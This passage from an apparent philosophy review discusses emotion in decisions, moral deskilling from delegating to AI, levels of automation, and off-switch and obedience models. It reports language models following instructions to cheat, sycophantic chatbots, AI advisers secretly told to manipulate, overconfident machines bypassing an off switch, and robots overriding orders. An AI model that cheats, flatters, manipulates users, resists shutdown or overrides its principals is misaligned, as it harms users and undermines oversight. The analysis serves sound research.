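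The features Roeser lists are morally important, but it is less clear that people need emotion to see them. A philosopher can object calmly to an imposed risk. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* describes a rival view that emotion only intensifies people's disapproval of acts they already believe are wrong. Roeser also relies on evidence from Damasio's patients, but their behaviour has other explanations.

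Roeser takes a more modest position in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2020), a later reply to critics. She calls emotions a fallible source of moral knowledge that people must check against facts, logic and the views of others. The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm had objected that the theory gives no test for when an emotion is right. Roeser replies, fairly, that other ways of forming moral beliefs have no infallible test either. Designers need only her more modest position. If a patient is indignant that nobody mentioned an alternative to surgery, his indignation is a good reason to find out whether someone withheld it.

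### Feelings about the decision and feelings from elsewhere

An emotion can give a person information about a decision only if the decision caused it. A man's irritation at not finding a parking space gives him no information about radiotherapy, but it may still affect how he uses advice. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* cites an experiment in which feelings unrelated to the task changed how people used an AI's advice. Highly aroused people were more likely than calmer ones to follow advice that came with an explanation, while the calmer ones preferred advice without one.

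Using the software can also cause feelings. The same paper cites findings that explanations pleased people when a task was difficult but annoyed them when it was easy. In another study it cites, people who read about imaginary situations expected to feel bad about wrong advice and good about correct advice. But users often find out which advice was wrong too late for these feelings to be a useful warning.

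People may feel no discomfort that would alert them to an AI's influence. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, predicted that outside recommendations would create inner tension, especially when an AI also gave its reasoning. Participants' positive feelings declined during the session by similar amounts in every group. Their emotions and reported effort did not differ significantly whether the recommendation came from a person, an AI or an AI that explained itself. The questionnaires could have missed brief or subtle reactions.

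Emotional problems may also make bad advice harder to recognise. In the experiment with secretly instructed advisers, some advisers had psychological tactics as well as a hidden aim. According to *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 29% of the people who met these advisers in shopping scenarios reported signs of influence, but only 10% did in scenarios about emotional problems. A system that detects distress could use that information to comfort the user or to choose the moment when they are easiest to persuade.

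### Sympathy and numbers

Feelings respond poorly to quantity. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic invited people who had earned $5 for a survey to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so learning that many others needed help made people less generous to Rokia.

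The psychologist Paul Bloom builds a general case on such findings in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He says people tend to point it at those who are attractive, nearby or like themselves. One of his examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a dying girl on a waiting list for treatment. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were far more likely to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more.

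Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotions lead people to neglect probability, so they fear a vivid disaster almost as much when it is very unlikely as when it is likely. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk* (Sunstein, 2010), he adds that people's intuitive moral rules usually work well but go wrong when people apply them to situations they don't suit.

These findings are strong evidence against using sympathy to divide help among many people, but they do not show that people would decide better without emotion. Bloom himself recommends another emotion, compassion, which is a concern for others that does not require sharing their pain. Small and her colleagues also found that prompting people to think analytically reduced what they gave to a single child without increasing what they gave to many people. Calculating that a thousand children need more food than one does not make anyone care about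 them. Roeser thinks people can extend compassion from those close to them to strangers, though she admits that this is especially difficult.

### Does AI remove soft values from work?

In *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace*, Danielsen (2023) argues that organizations lose something when software replaces human decision-makers. She contrasts instrumental values, which people can measure, with "soft values" such as trust, responsibility and care. Following Nussbaum, she holds that soft values grow out of human needs. She concludes that software can't apply soft values because it has no needs and nothing to lose, and that workers who stop making decisions lose the chance to practise these values.

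Her evidence comes from interviews that other researchers conducted at a large German bank. Employees used to decide which customers got loans, until the bank gave these decisions to a system called CleverLoan. The staff could neither change the system's decisions nor fully explain them. One employee said she "more or less" no longer cared which loans went through. Others felt a moral burden when two apparently identical customers got different interest rates. But the bank's profits rose, some employees were relieved to have less responsibility, and staff reported that customers accepted a refusal more easily from a machine.

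Danielsen interprets this acceptance as powerlessness, but it might also reflect a belief that a machine has no favourites. The evidence about customers comes from employees, so it can't settle the matter. Her claim that software cannot apply soft values is also too strong. A bank could program a rule that gives recently widowed customers more time to pay, and the rule would express its makers' compassion even though the program feels none. Software is more likely to fail a customer whose hardship nobody foresaw, because a good decision then depends on someone noticing the hardship, an ability close to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

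The argument applies less clearly to advice. The bank's employees stopped caring after they lost the power to affect the outcome, and an employee who receives a recommendation still has that power. If she can call a customer, hear about his divorce and approve the loan anyway, she still has reason to care. But if her manager questions her every time she departs from the recommendation, she is in almost the same position as the CleverLoan staff, whatever the software is called. No experiment has yet compared the two arrangements directly.

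A World Economic Forum article (2024), based partly on interviews with managers, suggests that AI could have the opposite effect and push workplaces to develop human skills, as managers talk to employees to check that they understand work a machine helped to produce. The article presents this as a possibility that requires deliberate effort, so it does not contradict what happened at the bank.

### A patient's dread of surgery

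Suppose the 74-year-old with prostate cancer dreads surgery. If he believes that one man in ten dies during the operation, his dread rests partly on an error that a doctor or a program can correct, because the real figure is far below one in a hundred. If his brother died last week, he might dread any decision, and since his cancer grows slowly, he can safely wait to see whether the feeling passes.

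He may instead know the facts and simply hate the thought of an operation. His dread is then a preference, and the rational-agent model can count it against surgery. But the tool has to avoid counting the same thing twice. If he dreads surgery because it could leave him incontinent, and the tool has already lowered surgery's score for that risk, any further deduction for dread should cover only the distress of being afraid.

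His dread could also be evidence about what he values. Perhaps he watched a friend stop going out after the same operation, and he is afraid of losing his own evenings with other people. If he feared only the operation, he might happily choose radiotherapy. But if he fears being stuck at home, he should also ask about radiotherapy's effects on the bowel, which could keep him there too. A tool would miss this difference if it recorded "afraid of surgery" as a preference or dismissed his fear as a bias.

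Measuring his pulse or voice could not distinguish these cases, because it would show that he is afraid but not what he is afraid of. His doctor might be able to tell them apart by talking with him. She could give him the correct figures, ask which part of surgery frightens him most, and raise the subject again at the next appointment. If he decides that surgery is right for him but is still terrified, like the nervous passenger, she can help him with the terror instead of ruling out the operation.

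### What to delegate

Software can do much of this work. It can correct a patient's false beliefs about risk, ask what lies behind a fear, and remind him of an answer he gave on a calmer day. Letting it choose the treatment is harder to justify while he is still finding out what he cares about, because his reactions to the options help him find out. Once he knows, the value of emotion is no longer much of an argument against delegating the choice, since he could tell the software what he fears and how much it matters.

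Emotions need a different role in decisions that divide help among many people. A hospital that orders its waiting list by sympathy will favour the patients whose stories the staff happen to know. People's emotions can help them decide what should move a patient up the list, such as urgency or years of waiting, and software can then apply the same rule to everyone. Staff should still be able to flag a patient whose situation nobody foresaw when writing the rule, as long as someone weighs the exception against the needs of the patients who would wait longer.

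## What does handing over decisions do to skill and character?

When a rule orders a waiting list, someone must be able to notice patients the rule doesn't fit. Aristotle thought people acquire this ability, which he called *phronesis* or practical wisdom, by making decisions. If he was right, software that decides well could still leave its users worse at deciding.

### Learning to decide by deciding

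In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtue to a craft, saying that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He says the young can excel at geometry without being practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which people learn about only through experience.

A young doctor may accept that she owes patients the truth and still not know how to tell a frightened man that his cancer has spread. She has to judge how much he wants to hear today and whether to wait until his wife arrives. She learns this by having such conversations, seeing how patients react, and getting from colleagues the kind of correction MacIntyre thought everyone needs.

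Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find a way to any goal. A salesman may be clever at exploiting lonely customers. A practically wise person must also want the right things, so on this account skill in deciding and good character develop together. The philosophers Tsai and Ku add that practically wise people know why they succeed in living well. A doctor who reads out a kind and accurate message drafted by a chatbot may do the right thing without knowing why it is right.

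### The argument that delegated judgment decays

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Factory machinery made the knowledge of machinists and artisans less valuable. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned that newer technology could do something similar to moral skills, though she thought it could also strengthen them. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, explains her idea as a loss of moral skill through lack of practice.

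The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman later applied Aristotle's account to the many small judgments that AI systems now make. CommonWealth Beacon's *The promise and pitfalls of everyday artificial intelligence* gives some of Eisikovits's examples, including choosing a film, approving a mortgage and deciding who deserves a promotion.

The argument these philosophers share has six steps:

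1. People acquire and keep practical wisdom by making decisions and learning from the results. (Empirical)
2. AI systems are taking over many of the decisions that provide this practice. (Empirical)
3. People do not get equivalent practice from other decisions. (Empirical)
4. Their practical wisdom will therefore weaken, and some young people will never acquire it. (Follows from steps 1 to 3)
5. Practical wisdom is valuable in itself as well as useful. (A value judgment)
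6. People therefore lose something by delegating these decisions, even if the machine decides well. (Follows from steps 4 and 5)

Judgment clearly seems to improve with practice, but how quickly it fades without practice has to be measured. Adults who haven't cycled since childhood can usually still ride a bicycle, while airline pilots who rely on automation get worse at flying by hand. Practical wisdom could resemble either skill. The claim that people who hand over decisions don't get equivalent practice elsewhere is easier to doubt, because a manager who no longer reads job applications may spend the time talking to her staff. The Australian National University's research plan, *TWCF Project Description*, proposes to test the empirical claims with social psychology experiments, since the technology is changing too fast to wait for a study that follows people for years.

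People may lose skill at making decisions even when they remain formally in charge. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argued that soldiers risk moral deskilling even if a human stays "on the loop", supervising an automated weapon and able to intervene. Similarly, a loan officer who approves a hundred sound recommendations a day gets very little practice at judging applications.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

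Evidence on moral judgment is scarce, so the debate relies heavily on evidence about skills that are easier to measure. One example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the program arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.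 The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

The trial assigned AI days at random, but this comparison was between an earlier and a later period, and other things had also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that rushed or tired doctors could have missed more adenomas for that reason alone. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 percentage points, which would be expected if its earlier three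 months had been unusually good.

When the program was on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 22.4% when it was off and 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may therefore exaggerate the benefits of AI, because doctors in the comparison group have already come to depend on it. But weaker unaided performance alone would not explain why the rate with AI was below the original one. That shortfall could be due to chance, or to a heavier workload, which would affect every examination.

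Another study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall. Doctors who had started with high rates seemed to improve. The study analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years, half of them examined with AI, and was also observational. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the same researchers write that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and method to support a firm conclusion.

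Even if AI did cause the Polish decline, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the program's marker. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI. Aristotle would count a habit of careful looking as part of the skill, but that habit should be easier to restore than knowledge.

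Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomized trial by researchers at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was particularly clear on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The article also describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

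These are all technical skills, with answers that someone can check. Evidence about them is not enough to conclude that people who delegate decisions about promotions or loans become less fair or less perceptive.

### Cheating through a machine

Delegation may affect people's conduct long before it affects their skills. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report the results of ten private die rolls, and paid them one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

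| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second experiment, another 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

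Köbis and colleagues explain the results by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to instruct the machine to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine and can avoid thinking about it. The range of options might explain part of the difference, since only one of the dial's seven settings stood for complete accuracy. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

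When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from people. Three language models followed 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and a fourth followed 79%. Human agents often refused, although obeying would have earned them money. The models are now old, and an explicit ban on misreporting made them cheat less. Still, a company that replaces its clerks with software loses people who might have refused a dishonest order.

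These experiments show that an interface can make dishonesty easier. Aristotle would expect people who cheat this way every day to become less honest in general, but single-session experiments can't test that.

### Advice that flatters

To learn from experience, people have to recognise when they have acted badly. A chatbot that takes its user's side makes this harder. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

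They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, with flattering replies | Willingness to repair the conflict |
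|---|---|---|
| First, imagined conflict | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Second, imagined conflict | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Third, real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the imagined conflicts. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

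The percentages compare flattery with criticism. The experiments had no neutral group because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people tended to take even neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without advice. The participants were all in the United States. The experiments measured what they intended to do after one exchange, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

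People rated the flattering replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes users will choose advisers that improve their judgment. But if criticism accounts for part of the gap, a chatbot could also help people see their own faults.

### A theory of managers' judgment

The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes a theory of when generative AI weakens or strengthens managers' practical wisdom, which Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues published in the *Academy of Management Review*. In this theory, managers under severe time pressure use AI as a shortcut. They stop asking questions and seeking other people's views, so they learn less about their employees and customers. Managers who will have to justify their decisions are more likely to use AI to test their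 own reasoning. Since AI often can't explain its answers well, these managers have to work out the missing reasons themselves, which improves their judgment.

This model is theoretical, so it offers predictions to test but no measurements. Its prediction about time pressure is plausible, but the one about accountability seems too hopeful. In the trial of 50 analysts, most of those who explained their choices repeated the agent's arguments. A manager who must justify a promotion can likewise ask a chatbot for a justification. Accountability would be more likely to train her judgment if her boss asked follow-up questions that she had to answer without the chatbot.

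### Do skills disappear or shift?

In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their skills to other tasks. If a program reliably finds adenomas, a doctor can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. On this view, the change is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the program is wrong or unavailable.

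In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang similarly argues that machines could take over tiring, simpler moral tasks, leaving people more attention for harder ones, and that people could learn from cases where they and the machine disagree. Yang's condition is that people keep the final moral authority, because a machine can't bear responsibility.

But people often prepare for hard tasks by doing simple ones. A loan officer who has interviewed hundreds of ordinary applicants knows when an application is unusual, while a new colleague who sees only the unusual ones has nothing to compare them with. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor also doubts that automation will always create new and richer kinds of work, as it eventually has in the past. She thinks current technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern.

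Some losses of skill are harmless. Few drivers regret that satellite navigation has made them worse at reading maps. The Irish philosopher John Danaher argued in 2018 that the risk of mental decline is no reason to reject all AI assistants, because the risk depends on the task. If a task matters only for its result, as booking a meeting does, people can hand it over and spend the time on something they value more, provided the assistant will be there when they need it. If the effort is part of the value, as when someone comforts a partner, they should be more careful about handing it over.

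Danaher's test works well for one task at a time, but Eisikovits and Feldman worry about the cumulative effect of handing over many. Although each small judgment may be worth little by itself, making thousands of them could be how people learn to judge. This reply is more convincing for some judgments than others. Choosing films probably doesn't train anyone's character, but a bank employee who decides on loans has to weigh fairness against sympathy and live with the results.

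Software could also be designed to train its users. It could ask the loan officer what she would decide and why, then show her a similar case that ended badly, instead of giving her a recommendation. This is close to Koralus's proposal for systems that behave like philosophy tutors. To test whether the training works, researchers would have to take the software away after some months and see whether she decides better than colleagues who never had it. The experiments on cognitive forcing measured only how well people decided while using the software.

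### Is there a stable character to lose?

The deskilling argument depends on people having lasting traits that can strengthen with practice and weaken without it. Situationists, such as the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, doubt this, arguing that conduct depends much more on circumstances than on traits like honesty or compassion.

One of their main examples is a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building to give a talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. Some were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of American schoolchildren and found that cheating in one situation poorly predicted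 cheating in another.

Köbis and colleagues' results seem to support the situationists. Random assignment to a different interface cut honesty from about 95% to 15%, though the two groups presumably had similar characters. If circumstances have this much influence, a better interface may do more to protect honesty than years of moral practice.

Some defenders of character reply that Aristotle never thought virtue was common, so it is no surprise that most people fail such tests. This protects his theory but weakens the argument about AI, because people who never had much practical wisdom have less to lose. A better reply is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one question is a poor measure of intelligence. When psychologists combine many observations of the same people, they find more consistent differences between them.

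The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar replies that character lies in how people reason about situations, so it need not produce the same behaviour everywhere. A student who hurried past the man in the doorway may have cared about both him and the people waiting for the talk. Practical wisdom is the ability to see which mattered more, and most of the late students apparently lacked it.

The deskilling argument also works without broad traits. Doris accepts that people may have narrow, stable dispositions, and a doctor could be skilled at giving patients bad news without being brave or honest in the rest of her life. If practice builds such narrow skills, delegation can still erode them. Hovd (2023) argues in *Tools of war and virtue* that technology is most likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do. At the German bank that Danielsen discusses, better character would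 not have helped the customers, because the staff had no way to act on it.

### What to delegate, and when

If people develop judgment by making decisions, how much they should delegate depends partly on what they still need to learn. The 74-year-old with prostate cancer will probably choose a treatment only once, so he has little reason to practise. The deskilling argument therefore does not count against his using software, though he may have other reasons to decide for himself.

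His urologist will face the same choice with many other patients and must be able to notice when the software is wrong. She already has that skill, so she can delegate a good deal as long as she maintains it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, since good results with AI could hide a decline in what doctors can do alone.

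Handing decisions to a program puts beginners at greater risk than experts. An expert who stops practising may recover the skill, but a trainee who has always followed a program has no skill to recover and may not realise that anything is missing. The media scholar Charles Ess warns of people who have never learned what it means to govern themselves and so do not miss it.

Trainees may still benefit from using AI. The *Reply to Henry and East* cites a study by Orzeszko and colleagues, who found that trainees who started with computer-aided detection later performed better colonoscopies. Banning AI for trainees could also harm patients if a trainee misses a growth that the program would have marked. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, suggest combining some training sessions without AI, regular tests of competence, and teaching on the growths that are easiest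 to miss.

The order of work matters too. A trainee urologist could write down what she would advise the 74-year-old before she opens the tool, then discuss with her supervisor any difference between her advice and the tool's. She could practise the same way on old cases with known outcomes, where her mistakes would not hurt anyone. As she improves, she can leave more of the routine calculation to the tool, because she will be better able to tell when a patient is not routine.

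## How much control should go to the machine if accuracy is all that counts?

Suppose a hospital wants only the most accurate decisions, and cares about its doctors' skill and its patients' wish to choose only as far as they affect accuracy. It still has to decide how much control to give its software, because it has many options between having doctors work alone and having the software work alone.

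### Levels of automation

The best-known scale of these arrangements comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles, and distinguished ten levels of automation. In simplified form, the computer:

1. does nothing, so the person does everything;
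2. lists all the options;
3. narrows them down to a few;
4. recommends one;
5. carries out its recommendation if the person approves;
6. carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time;
7. acts, then informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person;
10. acts alone and ignores the person.

The prostate tool is at level 4 if it recommends surgery. If it booked the operation once the patient agreed, it would be at level 5. If it booked the operation unless he objected within two days, it would be at level 6.

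Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced this single scale with one for each stage of a decision: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The prostate tool could collect test results and estimate survival without help, leave the choice of treatment entirely to the patient, and then book his appointments automatically. To set the levels, designers would first consider the effects on people, such as workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

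Critics of the ten-level scale object that it makes automation and human control look like opposites. A tool that recalculates a forecast whenever the patient changes an assumption automates more of the work and also gives the patient more control. Both schemes help designers describe an arrangement, but the hospital also needs a way to find which arrangement produces the fewest mistakes.

### When to advise, withhold advice or automate

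*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* compares three arrangements: a person alone, a person with an AI's advice, and the AI alone. It measures each by its average loss, a number for how bad the mistakes are, such as the squared error of a forecast. For squared error and similar measures, the paper proves that:

benefit of advice = value of the added information − cost of misuse

In symbols, this is

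L(H) − L(H + AI) = v(A | H) − E[L(d\*, d)]

The left side is the person's average loss without the AI minus her average loss with it. v(A | H) is what a rational agent who already had the person's information, H, would gain from the AI's signal, A. The last term is the average loss from making the person's decision, d, instead of that agent's decision, d\*. If this loss from misusing the advice is larger than v(A | H), the person decides better without the advice.

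The information an AI adds can be far more useful than its performance alone would suggest. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and they rely on different evidence. If only one is consulted and raises the alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both raise it, the chance is 83%. When treatment is justified only at a high probability, the doctor and the AI are valuable together but not much use alone.

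The accuracy lost to misuse depends on how the person errs. The paper assumes correlation neglect, so she double-counts any evidence that she and the AI both have. The loss therefore depends mainly on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that she already has.

Suppose a doctor is forecasting how long a patient will live. She has 12 equally informative clues about him, and her general knowledge of such patients is worth as much as another 12. The AI has the same general knowledge and some clues about him, two-thirds of which the doctor also has. It gives her only a forecast, so she can't see which clues it used. The paper's formulas give the following average squared errors, scaled so that the doctor's error without the AI is 100.

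| AI's clues | Shared with the doctor | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Rational agent with the doctor's clues and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 133 | 101 | 97 |
| 12 | 8 | 100 | 96 | 91 |
| 15 | 10 | 89 | 93 | 86 |

With 6 clues, the AI's forecast would add about 3 points to a rational agent's accuracy, but the doctor loses more than 4 by double counting, so the hospital should withhold the forecast. With 12 clues, it should show her the forecast, because she and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. With 15, it should let the AI make the forecast without her. The hospital should switch from withholding the forecast to showing it at 8 clues, and to automation at about 13.

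The pattern depends on the overlap:

- **Less than half:** advice helps however weak the AI is, until the AI is strong enough to do better alone.
- **From half to an upper limit:** as the AI improves, the best policy changes from withholding advice to giving it, and then to automation.
- **Above the limit:** advice never produces the best result. The person should decide alone until the AI is more accurate than she is, and the AI should decide alone after that.

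The upper limit is 1/2 + h / (2(g + h)), where h is the value of the person's clues and g is the value of general knowledge. In the example it is 3/4.

### Why automation wins in the end

As the AI gains clues, the doctor's unshared clues add less to its forecast, but she still counts the shared ones twice. Eventually the double counting reduces accuracy more than her unshared clues improve it. A rational agent would never reach this point, since she could copy the AI's forecast if she had nothing to add.

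The paper concludes that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This conclusion is too strong, even within the model, because the AI may run out of information it can access. If the doctor shared only a fifth of the AI's clues, the AI would need more than 37 clues to do better alone than with her. If software could access only 30 clues, because the rest came from examining and talking to the patient, the hospital would never have reason to remove her from the forecast.

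The switch to automation also comes later if people learn to use advice better. The paper suggests training people to recognise shared evidence, designing displays that separate what is new to the user from what she already knows, and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

Evidence from radiology partly supports the model. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's advice, unless radiologists' errors can be corrected. But those radiologists gave the AI too little weight, an error the model leaves out. Nobody has measured overlap across fields, so a hospital could not look up which pattern applies to it.

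### Systems that learn which cases to pass on

A hospital can let a program handle some patients' cases and pass the others to a person, a method called learning to defer. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel described an influential version in 2018. Developers train the program on past cases that include both the outcome and a person's answer. The program learns where it tends to be right and where the person does, and it passes a case to the person when the person's expected loss is lower than its own.

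If only accuracy counts, the program should pass a case to a doctor when the doctor is more likely to get it right, not whenever its own confidence is low. Suppose the program has a 70% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly, but doctors read such scans correctly only 60% of the time. The program should keep that scan. If it has a 90% chance on a scan that shows an old surgical scar, and doctors get 98% of those right, it should pass the scan on.

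In the usual version, the doctor receives the case without the program's forecast, so she can't count any evidence twice. But this also keeps her evidence from being combined with the program's. With the rare disease, one alarm implies only a 6.5% chance of illness, so neither the doctor nor the program would choose treatment for a patient flagged by both, who has an 83% chance of being ill.

The method also needs records of how people decide without help, which become scarce once everyone uses the software. If the program passes on more scans than doctors have time to read, a backlog can build up, so the best policy may be for the program to keep some scans that an unhurried doctor would read better.

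### The off-switch game

In these arrangements, the hospital determines who decides. An AI agent that can act on its own may have to determine this itself, by either going ahead or asking first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

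Suppose the act is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A person who always knew what was good for her would allow the good acts and stop the bad ones, so waiting for her would yield 0.6.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she blocks some good acts and allows some bad ones. Waiting yields 0.6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × *e*, or 0.6 − *e*. This is better than 0.2 only if *e* is below 0.4, the probability that the act is bad. In general, when the act looks good on balance, the machine should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. At 90% confidence, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 10% of the time.

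The person's response is valuable to the machine because it can improve the machine's decision. A machine that is certain about what the person wants gains nothing from the response, and will ignore anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are only boundedly rational, a machine must be uncertain about what they want to leave its off switch working. Ignoring people is sometimes sensible, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

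An overconfident machine is therefore dangerous. Suppose the act is good 60% of the time but the machine's estimate is 95%, and the person errs 20% of the time. The machine will act without deferring to the person and earn 0.2 on average, when deferring would have earned 0.4. Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which acts to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that excess uncertainty does more harm when the machine has more acts to choose from.

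This also assumes that asking takes none of the person's time or attention. If the time and attention it took lowered the payoff by 0.1, waiting would yield 0.5 − *e*, and the machine should defer only if she erred less than 30% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula for most of their calculations with fallible people. In this formula, errors become rarer as the stakes rise. With a rationality parameter of 0.3, the person in the example would err 43% of the time, so the machine should act at once. If the stakes were ten times higher, she would err only 5% of the time, and the machine should ask her. Such a machine would handle minor matters itself and consult her on important ones. But higher stakes do not always make people more accurate, as Agarwal and colleagues found when they offered radiologists a bonus.

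### When should a machine disobey?

People also give machines orders, which may be mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever seems best for her. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes. The paper proves that inferring what she wants does at least as well on average as obeying, provided the robot's model of her is accurate.

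In the simulations, the robot that inferred people's preferences from their orders obeyed less as it learned more. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from this robot, but they had to wait longer because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant assumes that patients care only about survival and side effects. A man caring for his sick wife tells it to reject a treatment that requires a month in hospital. The assistant cannot represent his reason, so it may classify the order as a mistake and book the treatment. In the simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more, and still did better than robots that always obeyed.

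Milli and colleagues therefore recommend richer models that err on the side of obedience. They also suggest checking how the robot responds to a person's first order, which it should nearly always follow because it still knows little about her. If its model implies that it should disobey that order, the model is probably missing something and the robot should defer to her. This check helps when the model omits some of her goals, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that behaviour alone can't show which of a person's choices are errors.

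### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

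| Her system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

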